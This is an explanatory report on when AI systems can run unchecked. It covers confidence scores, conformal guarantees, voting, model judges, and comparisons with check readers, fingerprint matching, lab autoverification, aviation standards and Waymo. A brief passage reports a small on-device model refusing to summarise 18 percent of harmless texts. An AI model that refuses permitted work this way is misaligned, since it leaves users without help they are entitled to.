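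A model that is right 99 percent of the time and reports 99 percent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which cases to hand over. Suppose another model reports 60 percent confidence in every right answer and 50 percent in every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, but handing over every answer scored below 55 percent would catch all its errors. With enough graded answers, an organisation can correct poor calibration by converting each score to the accuracy observed at that score. This normally keeps the answers in the same order, so it doesn't make the scores any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

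The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect sorting gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. In the example of 10,000 cases, the AUROC would be about 0.89. The table compares the example's score with a weaker one, assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

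| Share handed over | Errors removed, AUROC 0.89 | Error rate on the rest | Errors removed, AUROC 0.60 | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51 | 0.52% | 10 | 0.95% |
| 10% | 65 | 0.39% | 18 | 0.91% |
| 20% | 80 | 0.25% | 31 | 0.86% |
| 40% | 92 | 0.13% | 54 | 0.77% |

With the better score, handing over 5 percent of cases halves the number of errors. With the weaker score, even handing over 40 percent leaves the error rate above 0.6 percent, the rate at which unchecked use breaks even in the clerk's example.

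### How well confidence scores work

A model's stated confidence is often a weak guide to whether its answer is correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.60 for the stated confidence of four models. Scores calculated from the models' output probabilities did better, at 0.63 to 0.75.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) found that the best-calibrated scores can be among the least useful. The study tested several scores on 10,705 answers from a small language model, nearly all to questions whose answer appears in a given passage. The model got 81 percent right. When it rated its own answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was only 0.07, but the ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A threshold of 0.5 let almost every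 answer through.

A simple classifier that Alves and Vermeersch trained on the model's internal signals scored best. Its average gap was 0.22, three times as large, but its AUROC was 0.88. At the same threshold, it would have let through about 65 percent of the answers, and only 5 percent of those were wrong. The classifier was less effective on question sets outside its training data. It also needs internal signals, which closed models don't provide. For those models, a classifier that reads only the text reached an AUROC of 0.80.

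A model's confidence can also be a better guide to whether its answer is right after it has attempted a problem than before. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, before it attempted them and 0.79 afterwards. It may therefore be worth having the model attempt every case before deciding which ones to hand to a person.

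*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and compared their stated confidence with whether they were right. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25 percent confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The paper concludes that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model, was not the best calibrated, but the gap between the top two is too small to show in the published scores.

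As models make fewer errors, it gets harder to measure how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few errors on a set of exam questions to show whether the models' confidence could identify those errors. At a 1 percent error rate, a tester would have to grade about 10,000 answers to collect 100 errors.

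Some errors remain even with a strict confidence threshold. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examined models that choose from a fixed set of options. One of them, Jev, was at least 97 percent confident in 819 of its Portuguese answers, and 6 of those (0.7 percent) were wrong. An overall score can also hide poor performance on one type of request. For another model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.045 overall but 0.312 for requests about dates and times, although the measure exaggerates the gap in small groups.

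Asking a model the same question several times can show whether its answer is reliable better than asking how confident it is. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the small model that Apple lets app developers use on its devices. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8 percent but distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance (an AUROC of 0.47). When the team instead sampled several answers to each question and abstained if the answers disagreed, accuracy on the remaining questions rose from 43 to 83 percent. Every extra sample requires another run, and the method misses any wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

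A system can also abstain on the wrong cases. The Apple model confidently answered 69 percent of questions built on a false premise, but refused to summarise 18 percent of harmless texts. Pan and colleagues count abstaining because of incomplete or unsupported reasoning as reliable behaviour. By that standard, a system that rarely answers could look very reliable, so a report that includes abstentions in its reliability figure should also give the share of cases the system answered.

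### Guaranteed error rates

Some methods set the threshold so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit. The best known is conformal prediction. The tester runs the system on graded cases and finds a score that the right answer reaches in, say, 95 percent of them, with a small correction for sample size. For a new case, the system keeps every possible answer that reaches this score. If only one answer remains, the system uses it, and if several remain, a person decides. On average, the remaining answers will include the right one at least 95 percent of the time.

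This doesn't guarantee that 95 percent of the unchecked answers are right. Suppose there are two possible answers and the system keeps both in half of the cases. Those cases always include the right answer, so all the failures fall in the other half, where the error rate can be 10 percent.

Risk-control methods can limit the error rate among the cases the system handles itself. The tester chooses a confidence threshold, grades cases above it and accepts the threshold only if the upper confidence limit on their error rate is below the target. By the rule of three, getting that limit down to 0.25 percent takes about 1,200 such cases without an error. The calculation also has to allow for the number of thresholds tried.

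Both kinds of guarantee require exchangeability, which in practice means that the graded cases and the new ones come from the same mix. A change in the model or its inputs can therefore invalidate the guarantees. They also hold only on average, so the error rate for a particular language or group of customers can be higher unless the tester sets a separate limit for it.

In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) tested such methods on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where the system had to predict from the facts whether the court had found a violation. In a conformal test using Claude Opus 4.8 with a 90 percent target, the remaining answers included the right one 91.3 percent of the time.

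Saka, who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, then tuned a system on the full set of 1,000 cases, replacing the language model with a program based on word frequencies. It was right on 96.8 percent of the cases it decided alone, and it passed 96.3 percent of the cases it would have gotten wrong to a person. But these figures imply that it decided only about 16 percent of the cases. The court had found a violation in 89.8 percent of the 1,000 cases, so a program that always predicted a violation would have been right nearly 90 percent of the time without passing any to a person. A system with a weak confidence score can meet a strict error limit only by handing over most cases.

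### Voting and shared errors

Another option is to generate several answers and use the majority answer. If three answers each have a probability p = 0.01 of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.03 percent.

Majority voting cannot remove errors that every attempt shares. Suppose every attempt fails on the same 0.2 percent of cases, and each has another 0.8 percent chance of failing independently. A majority vote of three attempts would be wrong about 0.22 percent of the time, and a vote of eleven would still be wrong 0.2 percent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra repeated most of its mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam*, so voting could lower its error rate there only from 2.2 percent to about 2 percent.

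The classic test of independence used human programmers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

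Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together, about ten times as often as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different result after rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave common ones. They conclude only that voting may help less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

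*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Majority votes among three programs still lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

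However, more than half of the original average came from a single program that failed 10,469 times, and any two good programs would outvote it. Most groups of three never failed, but the rest failed on about 416 tests on average. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Voting worked well against one bad program but couldn't remove an error that most of the group shared.

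Mixing models helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs from a mix of models raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, 44 percent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When the programs came from a single model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the improvement expected from independent failures.

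### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better when errors are close to independent. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that gets 0.1 percent of moves wrong would make about 1,000 mistakes.

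For each move, the team sent several separate requests to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and counted each answer as a vote. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other, then used that answer as the starting point for the next move. It completed the whole puzzle without an error.

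If p is the error rate for one answer and k is the required lead, the wrong answer wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). This assumes that votes are independent and, as a worst case, that all the wrong answers are the same. At a 1 percent error rate and a lead of three, a wrong answer would win about one move in a million, so the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error would be 34 percent. A lead of four would raise that chance to 99 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

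The system also discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (short pieces of text). Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. Discarding badly formatted answers instead of repairing them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

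Several features of the puzzle made it unusually suitable for voting:

- Each move had one right answer, so a program could count votes by looking for exact matches.
- The current position and the previous move contained everything the model needed to know about earlier steps.
- The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.
- Errors rarely recurred. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times.
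- The team could calculate the right moves, which let it measure the error rate and choose the lead in advance.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether language models could carry out a very long task. Most office work is less suitable, because two good summaries of a contract rarely match word for word, and an ambiguous clause could mislead every copy of the model. The team leaves open which important tasks people can divide into such small steps.

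### Models as judges

When answers are free text, a second model can check the first one's work. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that UK business leaders do this, although they know AI makes mistakes. In the same survey, 56 percent had made a major decision based on AI output that later turned out wrong or misleading.

A model that judges another model's answers is likely to miss mistakes it would make itself. Kim and colleagues, who found that models often choose the same wrong answer, also had models grade each other's answers. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was incorrect.

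Using a judge from another company does not guarantee independence. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Suppose a model and its judge each err on 1 percent of cases. If their errors were independent, the judge would miss an error in about 0.01 percent of cases. If the judge shared half of the model's errors, it would miss errors in 0.5 percent of cases, fifty times as many. An organisation therefore has to measure what share of that particular model's errors the judge catches.

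### Exact checks

A program that adds up the lines of an invoice isn't prone to misreading them the way a language model is. Exact checks like this take little computation and give the same result every time, but each one tests only a narrow property of the output.

| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic total | A misread amount that makes the lines and the total disagree | The right amount paid to the wrong supplier |
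| Database lookup | A citation to an invented court decision | A real decision that doesn't support the argument |
| Software test | A wrong result on a tested input | A fault that appears only on other inputs |
| Machine-checked proof | An invalid step in the reasoning | A theorem that doesn't express what the user wanted |

A lookup is also only as good as its database. If a genuine decision is missing, the check will flag a correct citation.

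Tests can miss faults that matter at high volume. One program in Knight and Leveson's experiment had a fault that made it fail 607 times in a million tests. It would have an 89 percent chance of passing 200 random tests. Even the worst program, which failed almost 1 percent of the time, would have a 14 percent chance of passing.

A proof checker such as Lean can verify a claim about a program for every possible input, because it confirms that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. But someone still has to decide what to prove. If the theorem is only that a program's output is in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The theorem also has to require that the output contain all the original items. The reviewer of a proved program can concentrate on whether the theorem is the right one, which may take much less time than reading the program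 and its proof.

An exact check can be worthwhile even if it misses some errors. Suppose an arithmetic check in the clerk's example catches 60 percent of the model's errors at negligible cost, raises no false alarms, and sends the cases it flags to the clerk. The error rate falls from 1 to 0.4 percent, and using the remaining output without further checking gains about 97 cents an item instead of losing $2.

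Handing over doubtful cases could lower the error rate further. If the least certain 20 percent of cases contain 80 percent of the errors that remain after the arithmetic check, handing them over leaves an error rate of 0.1 percent on the rest. But if the check catches only errors that the confidence score would have flagged anyway, the rate stays at 0.25 percent, the same as without the check. To find out how much the two overlap, the organisation has to run both on the same graded cases and count the errors that neither catches.

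## How other high-volume systems run without checking every item

Long before language models existed, banks, police agencies and hospitals let machines handle items that no person checked. These systems also make errors, and one of the most successful got slightly more than 1 percent of its unchecked items wrong. Whether such a system can run depends on its error rate, what happens to doubtful cases, and what catches the errors that get through.

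### Bank checks

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a neural network system that reads the amounts on bank checks. The bank considered such a reader worthwhile if it could read half of the checks with less than 1 percent error and send the rest to people. The paper gives this threshold as 50 percent correct, 49 percent rejected and 1 percent wrong, so the 1 percent is a share of all checks. At that threshold, the system misreads one of the 51 checks in every 100 that no person reads, so the bank was willing to use a reader that was only about 98 percent reliable on those checks.

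The check-reading system reads the amount in numerals and ignores the one in words. It finds the places on the check where the amount might be, cuts each into pieces that could be characters, and scores the possible characters for every piece. It then discards any sequence that can't be an amount of money and picks the best of the rest. It estimates the probability that this reading is right, given the alternatives, and sends the check to a person if the estimate is below a threshold, much as Chow's rule requires.

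On 646 machine-printed business checks, the system read 82 percent correctly, got 1 percent wrong and rejected 17 percent. An earlier version also got 1 percent wrong but rejected 31 percent, so the improvement cut the manual work by almost half. One percent of 646 is six or seven checks, so the true error rate could have been from about 0.3 to 2 percent.

Banks began using the system in June 1996. The paper's results section puts the volume at millions of checks a day, although its introduction says millions a month. The system would misread the amounts on about 10,000 of every million checks. A later set of slides by LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, *Energy-Based Models for Sequence Labeling*, estimates that the system read 10 percent of all US checks, and describes its errors as "detectable later in the process". Banks have several chances to detect them. For example, the checks in a deposit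 should add up to the total on the deposit slip, and a customer who wrote a check for $45 will probably notice a withdrawal of $450.

The bank's threshold also gives a rough idea of what an error cost. An automatic reader that just met it would save people from reading 51 checks for every mistake it made. If people made hardly any mistakes themselves, the automatic reader could pay for itself only if a mistake cost less than reading 51 checks by hand. An uncorrected wrong amount could easily cost more than that, so the system probably made sense only because most errors were eventually found.

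### Fingerprints

The FBI compares the fingerprints of people under arrest, and of applicants for some jobs, with its criminal records. Examiners once did this around the clock, and the backlog reached a million submissions. According to Federal News Network's *Automated fingerprint matching at FBI allows employees to shift to higher-value work*, the FBI can now process up to 95 percent of its 180,000 daily submissions without human involvement, which specialists call "lights-out" processing. That leaves at least 9,000 submissions a day that still need a person. The unit once had between 400 and 500 employees and now has fewer than 100.

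*Defining AFIS Latent Print "Lights-Out"* (Meagher and Dvornychenko, 2011) explains how agencies process full sets of ten fingerprints without having an expert check every one. The software gives each possible match a score, and the agency sets two thresholds. If the score is above the upper threshold, the system treats the prints as the same person's and updates that person's record. If the score is below the lower threshold, the system treats them as different people's and may create a new record. An expert decides the cases in between.

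Agencies found suitable thresholds mainly through experience, and each had to set its own because the right values depend on the software and the size of the database. Software that wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons may be good enough to confirm one employee's identity, but a search through a million records would produce about 100 false matches.

Ten fingers also provide more evidence than one. In a 2004 test of 34 commercial systems, NIST, the US standards institute, found that the best system was 98.6 percent accurate with one finger, 99.6 percent with two and 99.9 percent with four or more, all at a false match rate of one in 10,000. If the system missed each finger independently and a match on either were enough, using two fingers would reduce misses from 1.4 percent to about 0.02 percent. The measured miss rate was 0.4 percent, probably in part because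 someone with one poor print often has others.

If a case goes to court, an examiner compares all the fingerprints again, which can reveal a false match. The person whose record is wrong also has a reason to complain. A missed match is harder to catch because the report shows no criminal record and the applicant has no reason to object.

Police treat prints from crime scenes differently. These are usually smaller and less clear than prints taken at a police station. Nobody knows which finger left them or which way up they belong, and some come from a palm, so there is more to search. Usually, an expert decides which prints are worth searching and marks their features, the software returns a list of candidates, and the expert compares each one. A second expert has to confirm any identification.

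Meagher and Dvornychenko set out seven levels of automation for this work and thought only the lowest two were feasible in 2011 or soon after. They also warned that automating one step could create more work at another. Software that searches every print, however poor, for example, gives the experts more candidates to compare. A 2014 journal version by Dvornychenko, Meagher and Garris, *Characterization of Latent Print "Lights-Out" Modes for Automated Fingerprint Identification Systems (AFIS)*, also concluded that crime-scene searches can't run entirely without people, but that experts can do much less of the work. The two kinds of search use similar technology on the same part of the body, and which one can run unchecked depends largely on the quality of the input.

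### Medical laboratory results

A large hospital laboratory can produce millions of results a year, such as the amount of sodium or glucose in a blood sample. Many laboratories let software release routine results to doctors without a technician reviewing them, which is called autoverification. If a result breaks any of a set of rules, the software holds it back, and a technician then repeats the test, dilutes the sample or asks for a new one.

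Krasowski and colleagues (2014), in *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center*, describe how one American laboratory increased its release rate from 40 to 99.5 percent over 13 years. Staff who once had to look at 600,000 of every million results now look at about 5,000. The rules hold back results in cases such as these:

- The instrument has reported a fault, or the value lies outside the range it can measure.
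- The result differs sharply from the same patient's previous one.
- The value is one that a living person could hardly have.
- Two results contradict each other. Albumin is one of the proteins in blood, so a sample can't contain more albumin than total protein.

The 99.5 percent measures coverage, not accuracy. In *Errors in a stat laboratory*, Carraro and Plebani (2007) tracked errors in 51,746 tests at an Italian hospital's laboratory for urgent work. Clinicians questioned 393 results, and 160 turned out to be errors, or 0.31 percent of all tests. The true rate must be somewhat higher, because the count leaves out errors that nobody questioned. About 62 percent of the 160 errors arose before the analysis, for example when the sample was unsuitable or came from the wrong patient.

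Rules like these usually catch impossible results but often miss wrong ones that look normal. If a nurse labels a tube with the wrong name, the laboratory may measure the sample correctly and still report a normal sodium level for a patient whose sodium is abnormal. The comparison with earlier results may reveal the mix-up, or the doctor may notice that the number doesn't fit the patient and order another test. Laboratories also regularly test samples with known values, which shows whether an instrument has drifted even when every patient's result looks plausible.

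### Aircraft and industrial safety systems

Engineers who design safety-critical systems usually start from a target failure rate. In aviation, US and European regulators limit how likely a failure can be based on how bad it would be.

| Severity | Example | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious injury to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
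| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The figure of one in a billion comes from old accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one such accident per 10 million hours for all systems together. They assumed an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each failure once per billion flight hours.

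The limit applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft or to each calculation its computers make. If a type of airliner flies 10 million hours a year and has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at its limit, any particular one will happen about once a century, but one of the 100 will happen about once a year.

Testing alone can't confirm such a low failure rate, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts and the number of backups. The rules also don't allow any single failure to be catastrophic. Regulators judge software by how rigorously its developers specified, reviewed and tested it, rather than assigning a failure rate to software mistakes. In flight, duplicate computers compare their results, and the system can shut out one whose results differ or hand control to the pilots. Incident reports and inspections reveal many of the faults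 that get past these defences, often before they cause an accident.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. It counts failures differently for systems that have to act once a year or less, such as an emergency shutdown valve, than for systems that work often or all the time.

| Level | Rare use: chance of failing when needed | Frequent use: dangerous failures per hour |
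|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A 1 percent failure rate can be quite respectable in the middle column. If the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once every ten years and the shutdown valve works 99 percent of the time, the tank will burst about once in 1,000 years. A system in constant use has to meet a very different standard. A language model that answers 1,000 safety questions an hour, and gets 1 percent of them dangerously wrong, fails ten times an hour. That is a million times the highest rate that level 1 allows. (A system also has to meet the standard's requirements for design and testing, so a low failure rate isn't enough to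 qualify for a level.)

### Error budgets

Internet companies often aim for 99.9 or 99.99 percent reliability, but they usually measure successful responses or uptime rather than correct answers. A team might set a target of successfully answering 99.9 percent of requests over 30 days. The remaining 0.1 percent is its error budget, a term that Google's engineers made popular. For a service with a billion requests a month, the budget is a million failed requests. If the team measures time instead, the budget is about 43 minutes of complete outage.

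The team can use its error budget however it likes, for instance on updates that might break something. Once the budget is gone, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service is back within its target. This makes the accepted error rate a deliberate choice, and it stops engineers from spending months raising reliability from 99.99 to 99.999 percent when users wouldn't notice the difference.

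A failed request is normally easy to spot because the user's program receives an error message or no reply, and it can try again. If requests fail independently 0.1 percent of the time, one retry lowers the failure rate to one in a million, though a retry won't help much while the whole service is down. Automatic monitoring can alert an engineer within minutes.

But most of these targets count a request as successful if the service sends a properly formed reply in time, whether or not the reply is true. Suppose a chatbot is available 99.99 percent of the time and gives the right answer 99 percent of the time. Out of a million requests, about 100 fail visibly, and about 10,000 get a wrong answer that the monitoring records as a success.

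An organisation could also set an error budget for wrong answers, but it would have to estimate how much of the budget it had used by grading samples. Ten errors in a sample of 1,000 answers, for instance, could mean that it has used only half of a 1 percent budget or exceeded it by about 80 percent.

### Error-correcting memory

Computer memory can be much more reliable than its individual parts. Memory stores data as bits, each either 0 or 1, and electrical faults or radiation occasionally flip one. Servers therefore often store 8 extra bits with every 64 bits of data. Each extra bit records whether the number of ones in a particular group of bits is odd or even. The groups overlap so that each possible single-bit flip makes a different combination of these records wrong. The memory controller uses that combination to find the flipped bit and flip it back.

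Suppose each bit has an independent one in a million chance of being wrong. Without the eight extra bits, about one 64-bit word in 16,000 would contain an error. With them, an error is uncorrectable only if at least two of the 72 bits are wrong. There are 2,556 possible pairs, so the chance is about 2,556 × (1/1,000,000)², or one in 390 million. The usual code also detects every double error, so the computer can stop instead of using bad data. An error can pass unnoticed only if at least three bits are wrong, which happens in fewer than one word in 10 trillion.

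Memory errors are not independent. Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber studied most of Google's servers over two and a half years for *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (2009). A memory module that had one error was far more likely than other modules to have another in the same month. Each year, about a third of the machines had at least one correctable error and 1.3 percent had an uncorrectable one. Because a faulty chip can corrupt several bits at once, some servers use stronger error-correcting codes that can survive the loss of a whole memory chip.

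Error-correcting memory depends on two properties that text lacks. First, only one in 256 of the possible 72-bit patterns is valid, so an error nearly always produces a pattern the controller recognises as invalid. A sentence with an invented dose, however, is as grammatical as one with the right dose. Second, a bit has only two values, so once the controller finds the wrong bit, it can correct it by flipping it. If a reviewer discovers that a model has cited a nonexistent court decision, the lawyer still has to find a real one that supports the argument, if one exists.

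### Driverless cars

Driving is much harder to automate than check reading, because a car has to handle whatever appears on the road. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that progress in self-driving is a "march of nines". He said a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine, and after that, "every single nine is the same amount of work".

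If Karpathy is right, each equal amount of work brings a smaller return than the last. On a million outputs, going from 90 to 99 percent reliability removes 90,000 errors. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent removes 9,000, and going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent removes 900. At $500 an error, as in the clerk's example, those three steps are worth $45 million, $4.5 million and $450,000.

Karpathy's evidence is his own experience, and he wasn't sure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three during his five years there. Either would mean roughly one nine every two years. He also recalled a flawless ride around 2014 in an early car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which didn't open a driverless service to the public until 2020.

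Language models may be gaining nines of reliability faster than that. If METR's trend in task length continues, the error rate on a short task of fixed length will fall tenfold every 12 to 20 months, depending on which failure curve is right. That steady pace fits Karpathy's claim, but the estimate extrapolates from tasks on which models still fail often.

Patel suggested that other uses of AI might advance faster than driving because language models already have much of the general understanding that driverless cars had to acquire, and because running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agreed that software spreads more easily than anything physical, but he thought models still had many gaps and that a software mistake could do almost unlimited damage. Patel also pointed out that a coding agent works much faster than a person, so even if it made a serious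 mistake only once in seven years' worth of human work, it could reach that mistake in far less time.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were also in 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The published figures imply about three of these, where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number, but even three times the underlying rate would be far below the human one.

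These are Waymo's own figures, and they are hard to compare with human driving. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises its estimate of how often human drivers crash to compensate. It also adjusts the estimate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research group, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that drivers normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries, which is almost the same as Waymo's figure. Reportable crashes were 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little. *Rise of the machines*, the paper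 behind these figures, adds that the driverless cars were seldom the main cause of a crash.

To compare these rates with the nines of a language model, we need to convert them to rates per ride. In February 2026, Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles and giving over 400,000 rides a week, or about ten miles per ride. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, about one ride in 150,000 involves an injury crash, so 99.9993 percent of rides don't. For human drivers, the estimate is one in 27,000, or 99.996 percent reliability. A self-driving car therefore needs four nines to match human drivers, and Waymo's fleet, which exceeds that, still has two or three injury crashes a week.

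People handle some of the doubtful cases for driverless cars, as they do for the check reader. Karpathy argued that the cars depend on remote staff more than passengers realise, and that companies have partly moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them", although he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one person for every 43 cars, too few to watch every car all the time. Over a week, their working hours average a little under two minutes per ride.

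Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies, and none disclosed how often remote staff help their cars. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much of the cars' safety record depends on this help. Remote staff can also introduce errors. All seven companies claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office (2026) says that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

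Crash rates also leave out some failures. A car that stops when it's unsure avoids a crash but can block the road. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes public concern over traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power outage. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews. A power outage can put hundreds of cars in the same unusual situation at once, and seventy people can help 3,000 cars only if the cars need help at different times.

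Driverless cars are closer to aircraft than to check readers in that no later step can undo a crash. Companies have to report crashes to the federal government, and a software fix can then reach every car. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warns that the current system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Which conditions hold for language models

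Check readers, fingerprint systems and laboratory software take a narrow range of inputs and give a usable signal when a result is uncertain. People have a good chance of finding an error later, and most errors can do only limited damage. Only some language model jobs come close to meeting these conditions.

| Job | Inputs | Sign of doubt | Later detection | Loss from one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
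| Reading invoice totals | Amounts of money | The lines and the total disagree | The supplier complains | At most the payment, if it's too high |
| Sending support requests to the right team | A few dozen topics | Two topics score almost equally | The wrong team forwards the request | Usually a short delay |
| Answering health questions | Anything a person might ask | Often none | Perhaps only when the patient gets worse | Possibly a life |

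Systems with narrow inputs are easier to test, and their mistakes are easier to recognise. A tester can collect invoices from every regular supplier, and a program can reject a total that isn't an amount of money. When users can ask open-ended questions, they may ask about something no test covered, and no simple rule defines valid advice. A free-form question resembles a crime-scene fingerprint, which may come from any finger and be missing most of its detail.

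Confidence scores also work better on short answers. A model that reads an invoice can compare the probability of "$450" with that of "$45", much as the check reader does. In free text, the same correct answer can be worded in thousands of ways, so a low probability may only reflect the number of possible wordings. A long answer also contains many claims, and one score for the whole text can't show which claims are doubtful.

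Detecting errors later also lets the operator learn how often the system is wrong. Agencies could set their fingerprint thresholds from experience because experts were already comparing the prints. A company whose chatbot gives bad advice may never hear about it, because the people who received the advice often don't know it was bad. Without those reports, the company can't use past errors to decide where to set its threshold.

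A limit on losses is the easiest of these conditions for an organisation to create. Suppose a model decides on refunds of any size and wrongly approves 1 percent of them. If it can approve only refunds of up to $50 and people decide the larger claims, 10,000 wrong approvals in a million decisions would cost at most $500,000. The model's error rate is unchanged, but the maximum loss is now small enough to plan for.

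An organisation can sometimes narrow an open-ended job in the same way. A support assistant that chooses from 200 approved replies can't invent a new policy. Staff can check each reply once, before any customer sees it, and measure how often the assistant picks the wrong one. Customers whose questions fit none of the replies have to wait for a person. An assistant that writes its own replies can answer some of those questions, but each answer may contain an error nobody has seen before.
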